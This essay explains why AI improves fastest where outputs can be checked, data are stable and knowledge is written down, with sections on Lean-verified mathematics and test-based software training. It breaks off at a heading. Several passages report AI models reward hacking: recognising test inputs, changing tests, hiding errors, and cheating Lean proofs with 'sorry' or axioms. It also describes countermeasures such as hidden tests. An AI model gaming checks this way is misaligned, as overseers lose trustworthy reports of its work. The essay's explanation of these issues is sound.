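# What makes a field of work vulnerable to AI: checkable outputs, predictable data and written-down rules

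## The argument and the three properties it names

Artificial intelligence (AI) has advanced much faster in some fields of work than in others. Several researchers have tried to explain the difference by the nature of the work. Their combined argument is that AI advances fastest in fields with three properties. First, a computer can check the outputs, so a system can practice alone and produce its own training data. Second, the past predicts the future, so what a system learned from old cases still holds for new ones. Third, people have written down the field's knowledge, so a system can read it.

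The idea about checkable outputs is the newest of the three. AI researchers gave it its current form in 2025, partly to explain why one program could be excellent at mathematics and poor at much easier tasks. The idea about predictable data goes back to psychologists who asked when experience makes an expert's hunch trustworthy, and the one about written-down rules to economists who asked which jobs computers could take over once someone spelled out the rules.

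### How a language model learns

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learns by imitation. Developers have it guess each next word in an enormous amount of text and adjust its internal numbers to make the correct word more likely. Because the text supplies the right answer, nobody has to grade the guesses. Developers can then train the model the same way on worked solutions that people wrote for the purpose. But a model that copies human solutions is "inherently capped" by those examples, as the Chinese company DeepSeek put it in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

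In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, each attempt gets a score, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model has no text to copy, so the score is the only information about how to change it. The model can't learn without a score, and it learns the wrong thing if the score is misleading.

People can supply the scores by saying which answers they prefer, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree. A checker, which many papers call a verifier, is an automatic procedure that accepts, rejects or scores an output. A training score that comes from a checker instead of a person's opinion is called a verifiable reward. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the switch to such rewards as an improvement because it removes the need for human feedback. DeepSeek used simple checkers: a rule compared the model's final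 answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, and a computer ran the model's code on test cases. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

The same training helped much less with writing and open-ended questions. For those, DeepSeek trained another model to score answers for helpfulness, and it used those scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final round of training. It found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without improving its answers.

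A checker also removes the need for a stock of human examples. *RLVE* (2025) pairs checkers with small programs that generate problems. One program produces lists of numbers to sort and makes them longer to raise the difficulty. Another generates Sudoku puzzles, and its checker tests whether a completed grid obeys the rules, so nobody needs to have solved the puzzle beforehand. Problems, attempts and solutions that a system produces itself, and keeps only if a checker accepts them, are self-made training data, and there is no obvious limit to the supply.

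### Verifier's law

The best-known statement of the argument about checking comes from the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025), who starts from an observation about effort. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve and almost none to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. And some things are far harder to check than to propose: anyone can invent a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Verifier's law, as Wei calls it, states that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Five conditions make a task verifiable:

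- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Speed: checking one solution takes a few seconds.
- Scale: many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
- Low noise: the result of the check follows the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
- Continuous reward: the check ranks solutions from worse to better, where a cruder check only passes or fails them.

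Wei gives the example of finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of side one, a problem that Google's AlphaEvolve system worked on. A computer can measure any proposed arrangement immediately and thousands in parallel, and a smaller outer hexagon is always better. The fifth condition is the least strict, because averaging pass-or-fail marks over many examples also gives a graded score.

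People can also make a task more checkable by doing work in advance. An answer key makes a contest problem trivial to mark. Reading a stranger's code for mistakes is tedious, but running a good set of test cases catches most of them in seconds. Once someone has written the key or the tests, every later check takes little effort.

This law is loose. Verifiability has no unit, so "proportional" means little more than "greater with", and a defender can always say that an unsolved task was not solvable. Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks (standard tests of AI) that researchers have proposed. But popular benchmarks nearly all meet the first four conditions, as Wei points out, because a test that failed them would be unlikely to become popular. Fast progress on a task that nobody can score would not show up in benchmarks. The opening section of Epoch AI's *How close is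 AI to taking my job?* (2026), "Searching under the streetlight", makes a related complaint about using benchmarks to forecast which jobs AI will be able to do. A better test of the law would be whether AI has progressed slowly in fields without a good checker.

### Specifying and verifying

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, reached a similar view in November 2025 by looking at the history of computing. In *Verifiability*, Karpathy argues that in the 1980s the best guide to whether a computer would take over a task was whether somebody could specify its steps, as they could for typing and bookkeeping. Modern AI doesn't need those steps. Developers set an objective, and training searches among possible programs for one that meets it. Because developers must be able to recognize success, this kind of software automates tasks whose results people can verify.

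Karpathy asks how far an AI can "practice" something, which requires a setting with three properties. It must be resettable, so that a new attempt can start from the beginning; efficient, so that the AI can make a great many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automatic process can score each one. Wei's conditions mostly describe how results are checked, while Karpathy's also cover the setting in which the attempts take place. This matters for work such as negotiation, where nobody can rerun a meeting with a different opening offer.

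Karpathy has since amended the argument. In a post about a talk in April 2026, he puzzled over models that could reorganize 100,000 lines of code and yet advise a user to walk to the car wash to wash a car (Karpathy, 2026). Verifiability alone did not seem to explain this, so he added an economic reason, which is that AI companies build training exercises for work that will bring in revenue. In the talk itself, published by its host, Sequoia Capital, as *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), he described the two conditions as "verifiable" plus "labs care". He also said that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, even writing, if a panel of AI models acts as judge. Both remarks weaken the simple version of the argument, because AI companies may neglect a field whose work is easy to check, and work that is now uncheckable may become checkable, at some cost and with some loss of accuracy.

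The loss of accuracy matters because most everyday work tasks come without a checker. In *Veritas* (2026), researchers had an AI system write the missing checkers and compared their verdicts with official ones. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an AI carries out by typing commands into a computer, the generated checkers mostly erred by rejecting correct solutions. The official checkers more often approved wrong ones, an error called a false acceptance. False acceptances are worse for training because they teach the model to produce more bad work, while rejecting good work wastes attempts.

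### Stable data

Data are stable when past patterns hold in future cases. Research on human experts helps explain why this matters. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that expert intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders whose intuition was very good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they set out to find where they disagreed and ended up mostly agreeing. They concluded that skilled intuition is the recognition of familiar patterns, and that it requires an environment regular enough to have patterns, long practice, and quick, clear feedback.

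A burning building usually gives signs before it collapses, and fire commanders can learn them with experience. But if public information could reveal how a stock will do, the price would already reflect it, so there is almost nothing for a forecaster to learn. Kahneman and Klein therefore call the forecasting of individual stocks a "zero-validity" environment. They draw on a review by the psychologist James Shanteau that found real expertise among accountants, astronomers and chess masters, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and personnel selectors. Auditors appeared on both lists because they did well with hard data such as accounts receivable and much less well with soft data such as signs of fraud.

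A field can be stable and still involve chance. The odds in poker do not change from one evening to the next, so a player who learns them will win more over time. Distribution shift, a change between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, makes what the model learned less reliable. Kahneman and Klein do not use the term, but their conditions for replacing human judgment with an algorithm include a low likelihood that changing circumstances will make the algorithm obsolete.

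Machines can outperform people even where the patterns are weak. Kahneman and Klein cite an analysis of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared expert judgment with mechanical prediction. The mechanical method did better in 63 and the experts in 8, with no difference in the rest. Many of the tasks were noisy, and the formulas were often wrong too, but they won because they applied weak clues consistently, which people do not. An unstable field limits how accurate any forecaster can be, but it doesn't determine whether people or machines will be more accurate.

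### Codified and tacit knowledge

Codified knowledge is knowledge that people have written down as rules, texts or records. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people have but have not stated. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966, "We can know more than we can tell." For example, studying the theory of the motorcar does not make anyone a skilled driver. Klein's colleagues found tacit knowledge among nurses in neonatal intensive care, who could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first could not describe how. Tacit knowledge can become codified with effort. Through careful interviews, the researchers identified the signs the nurses were noticing, some of which were in no medical or nursing text, and turned them into a training program.

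Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) built Polanyi's point into a theory of what computers do to work. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* calls a task "routine" if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. They predicted that computers would replace people in routine tasks and make them more productive in the others, such as solving problems and dealing with people. They found, in American data on the content of jobs from 1960 to 1998, that routine work declined from the 1970s onward and nonroutine work grew, with the shift concentrated in industries that computerized fast.

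Their examples of nonroutine tasks included driving through city traffic and reading the scrawl on a personal check, because nobody could write out the rules for either. Machines now do both, having learned from examples without anyone stating the rules. Since automation no longer requires explicit rules, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) moves the dividing line from routine versus nonroutine work to measurable versus non-measurable work.

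Codification still helps because programmers need written rules to build a checker, and language models are trained to imitate written records. As an example of the second reason, Karpathy said in his talk that OpenAI's models improved a great deal at chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which he attributed to a large quantity of chess games in the training data. He was repeating something he had read, so this is only an illustration.

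### Why the properties come apart

The three properties often occur together, but they are distinct. A program can score any forecast of tomorrow's share price exactly and with almost no effort, and the price history is recorded to the second, but past prices are a poor guide to future ones. The neonatal nurses worked with stable patterns, but some of these were not written down until the interviews. A body of law may be written down in full and still leave open which of two arguments is better.

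A task can be routine and still be hard for a computer to check. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) sorts tasks by how new they are and by how well a computer can check them. A standard report is routine, but a person still has to read it. A new algorithm isn't routine, but an AI with a good set of tests can correct its own attempts at writing one. The tests can't determine what the algorithm is for, so somebody still has to say that.

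The first of two examples from professional offices is the line on a tax return that gives the tax due. Under an invented schedule of 10% on the first $20,000 of income and 20% on the rest, the tax on $50,000 is $2,000 plus $6,000, or $8,000. The rule is written down, and a few lines of code can check any answer, so the task meets all five of Wei's conditions or comes close. It is weaker on stability, because the schedule can change. If the threshold rose to $21,000 next year, the tax would fall to $7,900. A model that had only learned from last year's returns would then give an answer $100 too high, though a checker with the new schedule would catch the error immediately. Checking the calculation would not reveal that the taxpayer had left out a cash job, so the original $8,000 would pass, which would be a false acceptance.

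Suppose a client is suing for $200,000 and has an offer of $80,000 to settle. The lawyer puts the chance of winning at one half and the remaining costs at $30,000, so going to trial is worth $70,000 on average, and the lawyer advises accepting. The outcome will not show whether this was good advice. If the client accepts, no court ever rules, and if the client refuses and wins, the chance may still have been one half. The case cannot be reset and tried again. Lawyers would disagree about the odds, and clients about how much risk is bearable. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) offers a proof about that kind of disagreement: where people differ irreducibly about the right answer, no checker that always gives the same verdict on the same output can be perfectly accurate.

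The statutes and many past judgments are available to read, so a model can learn to write a fluent letter of advice. Its estimate of a one-half chance of winning could be tested only over hundreds of similar cases that went to trial, and only if courts kept deciding them in the same way. Stable data would then make the estimate partly checkable, but slowly.

### Three meanings of "vulnerable"

People who call a field vulnerable to AI may mean that AI's capability in it is growing fast, that its tasks are exposed, or that it will need fewer workers. The three properties directly affect only capability. Exposure is the degree to which AI could do or speed up an occupation's tasks, and it also depends on factors such as whether the work is physical. It is not a forecast of job losses.

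Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) argue in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* that existing exposure indices compare jobs with what AI can do now, so they built one based on which tasks AI could learn through reinforcement learning. They say the index does not predict whether employment in an occupation will rise or fall. That depends on how many of a job's tasks AI takes over, whether the wages saved cover the cost of building the training setup, and how much more people buy when the product gets cheaper. Related new tasks may also appear.

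The last factor can determine whether a firm needs fewer clerks or more. If AI doubles what each of 100 clerks can process and customers want 1.5 times as much, the firm needs 75 clerks. If customers want three times as much, it needs 150, even though the capability and the exposure are the same. The earlier wave of computers also changed the work within jobs. Autor and colleagues estimated that changes in what people did under the same job title accounted for almost half of the effect they attributed to computers on the demand for educated workers.

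The predictions below therefore concern only AI's capability. They are based on the three properties alone, not on evidence of how AI has performed in each field.

| Field | Can a checker judge the output? | Does the past predict the future? | Have people written the knowledge down? | What the argument predicts for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Yes, if the proof is in a form a computer can read | Yes; a proved theorem stays proved | Yes, for the most part | The fastest gains, possibly past the best people |
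| Software | Largely, by running tests | Mostly, though tools change | Yes | Fast gains, with errors where the tests do not look |
| Weather and share prices | Yes, by waiting for the outcome | Weather yes, prices hardly | Yes, as long records | Large gains for weather, small and short-lived ones for prices |
| Tax | Yes for the calculation, no for missing facts | Only until the rules change | Yes, in detail | Fast gains, with lapses after each change in the law |
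| Accounting | Partly; the books must balance, but balanced books can be wrong | Mostly | Yes, apart from judgment about soft data | Fast gains on routine entries, slower ones on fraud and estimates |
| Law | Seldom; a citation yes, advice no | In part | Yes, at great length | Fast gains in finding and drafting, slow ones in advice |
| Translation and copywriting | No; several versions may be equally good | Mostly; language changes slowly | Yes, in a vast stock of text | Competent imitation, then slower gains than in mathematics or software |

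## Mathematics: proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics should show the fastest gains of the seven fields, provided that its proofs are in a form a computer can read. Most aren't, because mathematicians write for one another in prose mixed with formulas and skip steps that a trained reader can fill in. Checking such a proof can take years. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes (11, for example, is 3 + 3 + 5). The first version had flaws, Helfgott believed he had repaired them, and the argument grew to more than 500 pages. A formal check confirmed the proof in November 2026, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI.

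### What a proof assistant does

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, in which every statement has one exact meaning. AI researchers mostly use one called Lean. To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, the user first defines an even number as one that equals 2k for some whole number k. Given two even numbers, 2k and 2m, the user must then supply a whole number whose double is 2k + 2m. If the user supplies k + m, Lean checks that 2k + 2m = 2(k + m), which follows from the ordinary rules of arithmetic, and accepts the proof. If the user supplies k × m, Lean cannot derive 2k + 2m = 2(k × m) from those rules and reports an error.

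Proofs of hard theorems consist of the same kind of step, sometimes millions of them. A person or an AI can find the steps by any method, including guesswork, because a small core program, the kernel, checks each step of the finished proof against a fixed set of logical rules. A tired human referee can miss a gap in a confidently written proof, but the kernel's check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how convincing the explanation sounds. This also lets people who have no reason to trust one another work together. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) explains that mathematicians can break a problem into small pieces, solve them separately and combine them knowing that each piece is correct.

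A user can still cheat in Lean by writing "sorry" in place of a missing proof, or by adding an axiom, an assumption that needs no proof. Anyone who added the conjecture itself as an axiom could "prove" it in one line. Both tricks are easy to search for. In a review of ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that the main files contained no "sorry" and relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

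Checking the statement is harder. The kernel guarantees that a proof establishes the statement in the Lean file, but a person still has to judge whether that statement is the intended conjecture. For instance, the twin prime conjecture states that there are infinitely many numbers p for which p and p + 2 are both prime. If the translator writes "or" instead of "and", the statement follows at once from Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would correctly accept a proof of it, but that proof would not establish anything about twin primes.

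### Generate, check, repeat

A checker this strict suits reinforcement learning well. Developers collect problems stated in Lean, and the model makes many attempts at each one. Lean checks each attempt, the results serve as the scores for training, and the improved model moves on to harder problems.

Suppose a model can prove a certain theorem in 1 of every 200 attempts. If it makes 400 attempts, the chance that they all fail is 0.995^400, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one success is about 87%. Nobody has to search for the correct proof, because the proof checker Lean rejects every wrong one. A grader who let through just 1 in 100 of the wrong proofs would, on average, accept about four wrong ones along with two right ones.

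If training raises the success rate to 1 in 20, the model needs only 40 attempts for the same 87% chance, and the developers can use the saved computing time on other problems. Training stalls when problems are too hard. At a success rate of 1 in 20,000, 400 attempts produce a proof about 2% of the time, and without an accepted proof the model has nothing to learn from. Developers therefore need a very large number of problems that range from easy to hard.

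That supply was the obstacle for a long time, because people had written few proofs in formal languages. Google DeepMind's system AlphaProof got around this by making its own formal problems. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) explains that AlphaProof joins a language model to AlphaZero, the reinforcement learning program that had taught itself chess, shogi and Go. The team trained a version of its Gemini model to translate ordinary mathematics problems into Lean. From about 1 million problems, ranging from middle school to olympiad level, it produced about 80 million formal ones for training, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). AlphaProof then searched for proofs, and every proof that Lean verified reinforced the model.

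Mistranslated problems do little harm in training. Each is still an exact statement, and AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them, so even a false one can yield a verified proof to learn from. The translator could therefore be much less reliable than the checker. For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, people translated the six problems by hand.

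During that contest AlphaProof kept training. It generated variations of each problem, proved the ones it could, and learned from those proofs as it worked towards solving the original. The easier variations gave it proofs to learn from when the original was too hard to solve at first. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A second system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. The comparison with the students favors the systems, which took up to three days on some problems, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours. Neither system solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

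DeepMind published the method in *Nature* in November 2025, and by then other groups had built on the idea. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists several systems that write proofs in Lean. One of them solved 11 of the 12 problems on the 2025 Putnam, a very difficult contest for American undergraduates, and two others solved all 12.

### The pace since 2025

FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, gives the clearest measure of how quickly AI has improved in this field. For its hardest level, Tier 4, professors and postdoctoral researchers each spent some weeks turning a small research question into a problem with an answer that a computer could check. Epoch once wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6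 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the Chinese news report *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (量子位, 2026).

The two scores come from slightly different tests. OpenAI found more errors in FrontierMath than expected, and in June 2026 Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. The revision can't explain most of the rise. At launch, all the models together had solved only 3 problems. If one model had solved those 3 and all 12 of the corrected problems, it would still have scored only about 35% on the revised set.

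AI also began to solve problems that no person had solved. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*), and they took an average of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so it reported results on about 9% of them.

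Three weeks later the company announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had proposed in 1991. Waves can focus very sharply, but only for a moment, and the conjecture limits how sharply they can focus on average over time. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The new proof covers every dimension, and it also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how large a set must be if it contains a line segment pointing in every direction. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl had made news in 2025 by proving the three-dimensional case of Kakeya, which the new proof includes.

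### How much of this came from formal checking?

The generate-and-check loop doesn't fully explain these results, because most of the best ones were translated into Lean only after the proof had been found. OpenAI's model wrote the local smoothing proof in ordinary mathematical prose on October 18 and finished the Lean version the next day, according to 爱范儿's *王的猜想，被AI一夜通关* (2026). OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes the same order for the ten results of August 2026. The model found the solutions, people worked with it to write them up, and the model then translated each argument into Lean.

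AI models have also produced some results without Lean. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI stressed that the model was a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training for mathematics. A group of outside mathematicians checked the proof. The OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 olympiad used no tools, including Lean, according to a summary on a forum for Lean users in the *Zulip Chat Archive*.

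Models do far worse when they have to settle an open problem in Lean on a fixed budget. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models 68 open Erdős problems and $300 of computing for each. GPT-6 Astra, which had nearly completed Tier 4, solved two (3%), and the other four models solved none. Bloom had picked the 68 from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty, which partly explains the low score. Still, the score is much lower than one would expect if repeated attempts checked by Lean were enough.

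All this concerns how the models found particular proofs, not how they were trained, and a model could train on Lean proofs for months and then write in prose. It is harder to tell how much each kind of training contributed. Training on checked final answers certainly helped, since DeepSeek-R1 made its large gains on contest problems that way. But a final answer reveals little about the reasoning behind it. The first three Tier 4 solutions relied on correct assumptions that the models had not properly justified. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved, said that AI had previously found numerical shortcuts to the answer, while Astra's solution was close to his own.

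A research proof has no final answer to compare with a key, so training on answers alone would not obviously teach a model to write one. Model judges, which are AI models that grade proofs written in prose, could fill the gap. The forum summary of the 2025 olympiad model suggests this. According to the summary, the model could check its own work much more precisely than earlier ones, a sign of a better training method or more frequent feedback during training. This is an outsider's inference, and OpenAI's general remarks about the model do not confirm it. AlphaProof remains the best evidence that formal checking can drive progress by itself, but that evidence covers only olympiad problems. The safer explanation for the research results of 2026 is that mathematics offers several ways to judge an attempt, of which Lean is the strictest and perhaps not the most used.

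AI's success in mathematics may also be partly due to mathematicians having written their knowledge down. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a solution may combine methods already in the literature, and hence in a model's training data, and that it is often hard to tell how much it relies on them. One of the October results showed that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the primes are spread out, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Such work can be excellent mathematics, but it depends on an extensive literature as well as on a checker.

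Formal checking may matter more now that AI can translate proofs into Lean much faster. In May 2026 Meta released AI translations of 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, and they were full of errors. In September Anthropic's agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in about 13 million lines of code, and experts judged the translation successful. By November, Quanta Magazine reported, Anthropic could do it in 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math translated the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to tens of thousands of pages, and says it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers in the process. If a model can translate its own prose proofs this quickly, developers can use Lean to score research-level work during training, and could apply the loop AlphaProof used on contest problems to open ones.

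For now, much of the new mathematics has no such guarantee. Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of the 372 October results, while Quanta Magazine put the share at about a third. OpenAI wrote that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", in a note quoted by *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of the results. When Leech and colleagues wrote, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which they considered normal for work at the frontier. Nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The risk of a mismatch is small for the zeta function, because the statement takes nine lines and uses the standard definition from Lean's library.

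### What the checker leaves out

Lean checks whether a proof is correct, whether the theorem is 2 + 2 = 4 or the local smoothing conjecture. It does not check whether the theorem matters, whether the proof contains an idea that mathematicians could use elsewhere, or whether anybody understands it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, a quantum computing researcher who read one of the August proofs complained that the paper spent pages on routine preparation and then introduced the crucial step without comment, as if it were obvious. The researcher said that the result's Lean proof gave no understanding.

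First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, had 30 experts spend two days in October 2026 grading five AI systems' solutions to ten problems. They graded exposition and use of earlier work as well as correctness. The best system solved nine problems, but a third of its answers received negative average scores for exposition. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven, and the experts found adequate citations in only four of its solutions.

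OpenAI has accepted part of the point. When it announced the local smoothing proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the company called its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organize groups that would try to understand the new results. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) saw no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, but had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas behind them would do new things with those ideas, some of them practical. He took this as a reason to keep human understanding at the center of research, unless people are content to leave the understanding to AI as well.

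A proof can be correct even if its author doesn't understand it, and this has become a practical problem for the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science where most papers prove theorems. The program committee explained that AI had made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. The committee feared that it would receive a flood of submissions and that speakers would be unable to answer basic questions about their own papers.

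For its 2027 meeting, STOC therefore limited each author to five submissions and ended anonymous review, so that authors have to take responsibility for their work. It also makes every submission public. All listed authors must be human, and they may use AI if they disclose any substantial use. An author must also appear in a video of 20 to 30 minutes and explain the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties. The video is meant to show whether the authors understand what they submitted, so it may not supply a missing proof or correct an error.

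The two previous meetings each drew about 800 submissions. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and perhaps many more without the new rules. STOC's public list shows 1,665. Submissions roughly doubled despite a limit on them and the extra work of making a video, but the list does not show how many of the papers AI wrote.

Lean could check the proofs in all 1,665 papers if they were written in its language, but people would still need time to understand them. If every paper comes with a video of at least 20 minutes, the 99 committee members and the outside reviewers who help them would receive at least 555 hours of video. STOC does not require reviewers to watch the videos, but it allows them to reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

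## Software: tests that catch some errors

A theorem that Lean accepts holds in every case it covers. Programmers mostly rely on a weaker checker, the test, which runs a piece of code on one input and compares the result with the expected one. Suppose an online shop needs a function that takes a price and a percentage discount and returns the amount to pay. A test might check that it returns $60 for a price of $80 and a discount of 25%. Code that subtracts $25 instead of 25% returns $55 and fails. But code that returns a negative amount for a discount of 120% can pass, because the test doesn't cover such a discount.

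Even so, tests make software one of the best fields for training AI. A computer can run thousands of them at once, and most finish in a moment. A failed test usually comes with an error message that points to the faulty line. Programmers also keep every version of their code, so an AI that breaks a program can go back to the last good version and try again. Before any test runs, the compiler, which translates a program into instructions for the machine, rejects code that breaks the rules of the programming language.

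Programmers also write down an unusual amount of what they know. A repository holds a project's code and its history, and public repositories on sites such as GitHub contain decades of work. A well-documented repair leaves a report of the problem, the corrected code, the reviewers' comments, and a new test that checks the repair by failing on the old code and passing on the new.

A model trained on last year's code may call a function that a library has since removed. This kind of distribution shift does less damage than most, because the program fails as soon as it reaches the call. Old training problems also stay usable, because a computer can run an old program with the old versions of its tools.

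### Making training tasks out of repositories

The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of AI programming, come from such records. Epoch AI explains that a model receives the problem report and the code as it stood before a human repair, then writes a change. A computer then runs tests that failed before the human repair, which must now pass to show that the fault is gone. It also runs tests that already passed, which must still pass to show that the model has not broken something else. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks are flawed.

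The supply of real repairs with usable tests is limited, and somebody has to rebuild the old software environment for each one. SWE-smith, a system that Yang and colleagues published in 2025, instead adds bugs to working code. It installs a project and confirms that the tests pass. Then either a small program alters the code, for example by deleting a loop or reversing a condition, or a language model follows instructions to introduce a subtle bug. The system reruns the tests and keeps only the bugs that make at least one fail. A language model then writes a problem report like one a user might send. Each bug has a known repair, the original code, and tests that can check other attempted repairs.

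Suppose the shop offers free shipping on orders of more than $50, and the system changes "more than $50" to "$50 or more". If one of the tests uses an order of exactly $50, that test now fails, and the bug becomes a training task. If no test does, the system discards the bug, because it would have no way to check a repair.

Yang and colleagues made about 50,000 tasks from 128 repositories this way. They had a stronger model attempt some of the tasks, kept the attempts that passed the tests, and trained a mid-sized model to imitate them. That model solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a record for open-source models at the time. Developers can also use the same tasks for reinforcement learning, with the tests supplying the score.

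With this method, untested code never yields a task, so a model is trained most on the parts of a project that already have thorough tests. It is also trained more on repair than on design, because damaged code has a known working version to restore, while a new feature has none until somebody decides how it should behave.

### What a wrong pass costs

False acceptances do the most harm on hard tasks. The careless grader in the mathematics example passed 1% of the wrong proofs, and because only 1 attempt in 200 was right, about two out of every three accepted proofs were wrong. Tests with the same error rate look much better when the model is better at the task:

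| Attempts that are right | Wrong attempts that pass | Accepted attempts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1% | 99% |
| 1 in 20 | 1% | 84% |
| 1 in 200 | 1% | 33% |
| 1 in 200 | 0.1% | 83% |

Wrongly rejecting good work does less harm than accepting bad work. If the tests in the 1-in-200 case also rejected a fifth of the correct attempts, the share of correct work among the accepted attempts would drop from 33% to 29%. OpenAI found that tests taken from real pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) can be too strict, because a programmer wrote them to validate one particular change. For instance, a test might require an exact error message that wasn't in the problem report.

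Reinforcement learning can make this problem worse, because a wrong attempt that passes the tests gets the same score as a right one. If training made both more likely in the same proportion, a model that started at 1 in 200 would end up passing the tests every time but doing the task correctly only a third of the time. How close training comes to this depends on why the wrong attempts pass, since a trick is easier to repeat than a lucky accident. For example, a function that always returns $60, whatever the price, passes the shop's one test. Models do sometimes learn tricks like this, such as writing code that recognizes the test inputs, changing the tests, or hiding errors. Developers respond by adding more tests, keeping some tests hidden from the model, and using other models to look for cheating. These measures lower the rate of false acceptance but don't bring it to zero.

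### Would the maintainers accept it?

In an open-source project, maintainers read each pull request and decide whether to merge it into the code. METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, studied how often maintainers would merge work that passes the tests. Four active maintainers from three of the projects behind SWE-bench Verified judged 296 changes by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written a change.

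The maintainers also judged 47 human changes that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers evidently disagree with one another, or are stricter now than their predecessors. METR allowed for this by treating 68% as a perfect score, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the tests. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

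The maintainers rejected some changes that the tests had wrongly accepted, because the changes did not solve the problem or broke other code. They rejected others for poor quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Such a change may work correctly, but the maintainers have to read and extend it for years, and no test in the benchmark measures how hard that will be. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the newer Claude 4 Opus, many attempts moved from failing the tests to failing only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality.

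The reviewers also looked at 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid fix for only one. So in these three projects, almost all of the tests' errors were bad changes that passed. The sample is small, and OpenAI's complaint about strict tests shows that other projects can differ.

METR doesn't treat the gap as a fixed limit on what AI can do, because each model had one attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again, and because METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the quality problems. The maintainers couldn't run the tests and were looking at old problems. METR saw signs that test scores were rising faster than the maintainers' scores, but the evidence was weak and mostly vanished when METR counted only the best model at each date. All five models are more than a year old, so 24 points is a poor estimate of the gap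 for current models.

### Porting Bun

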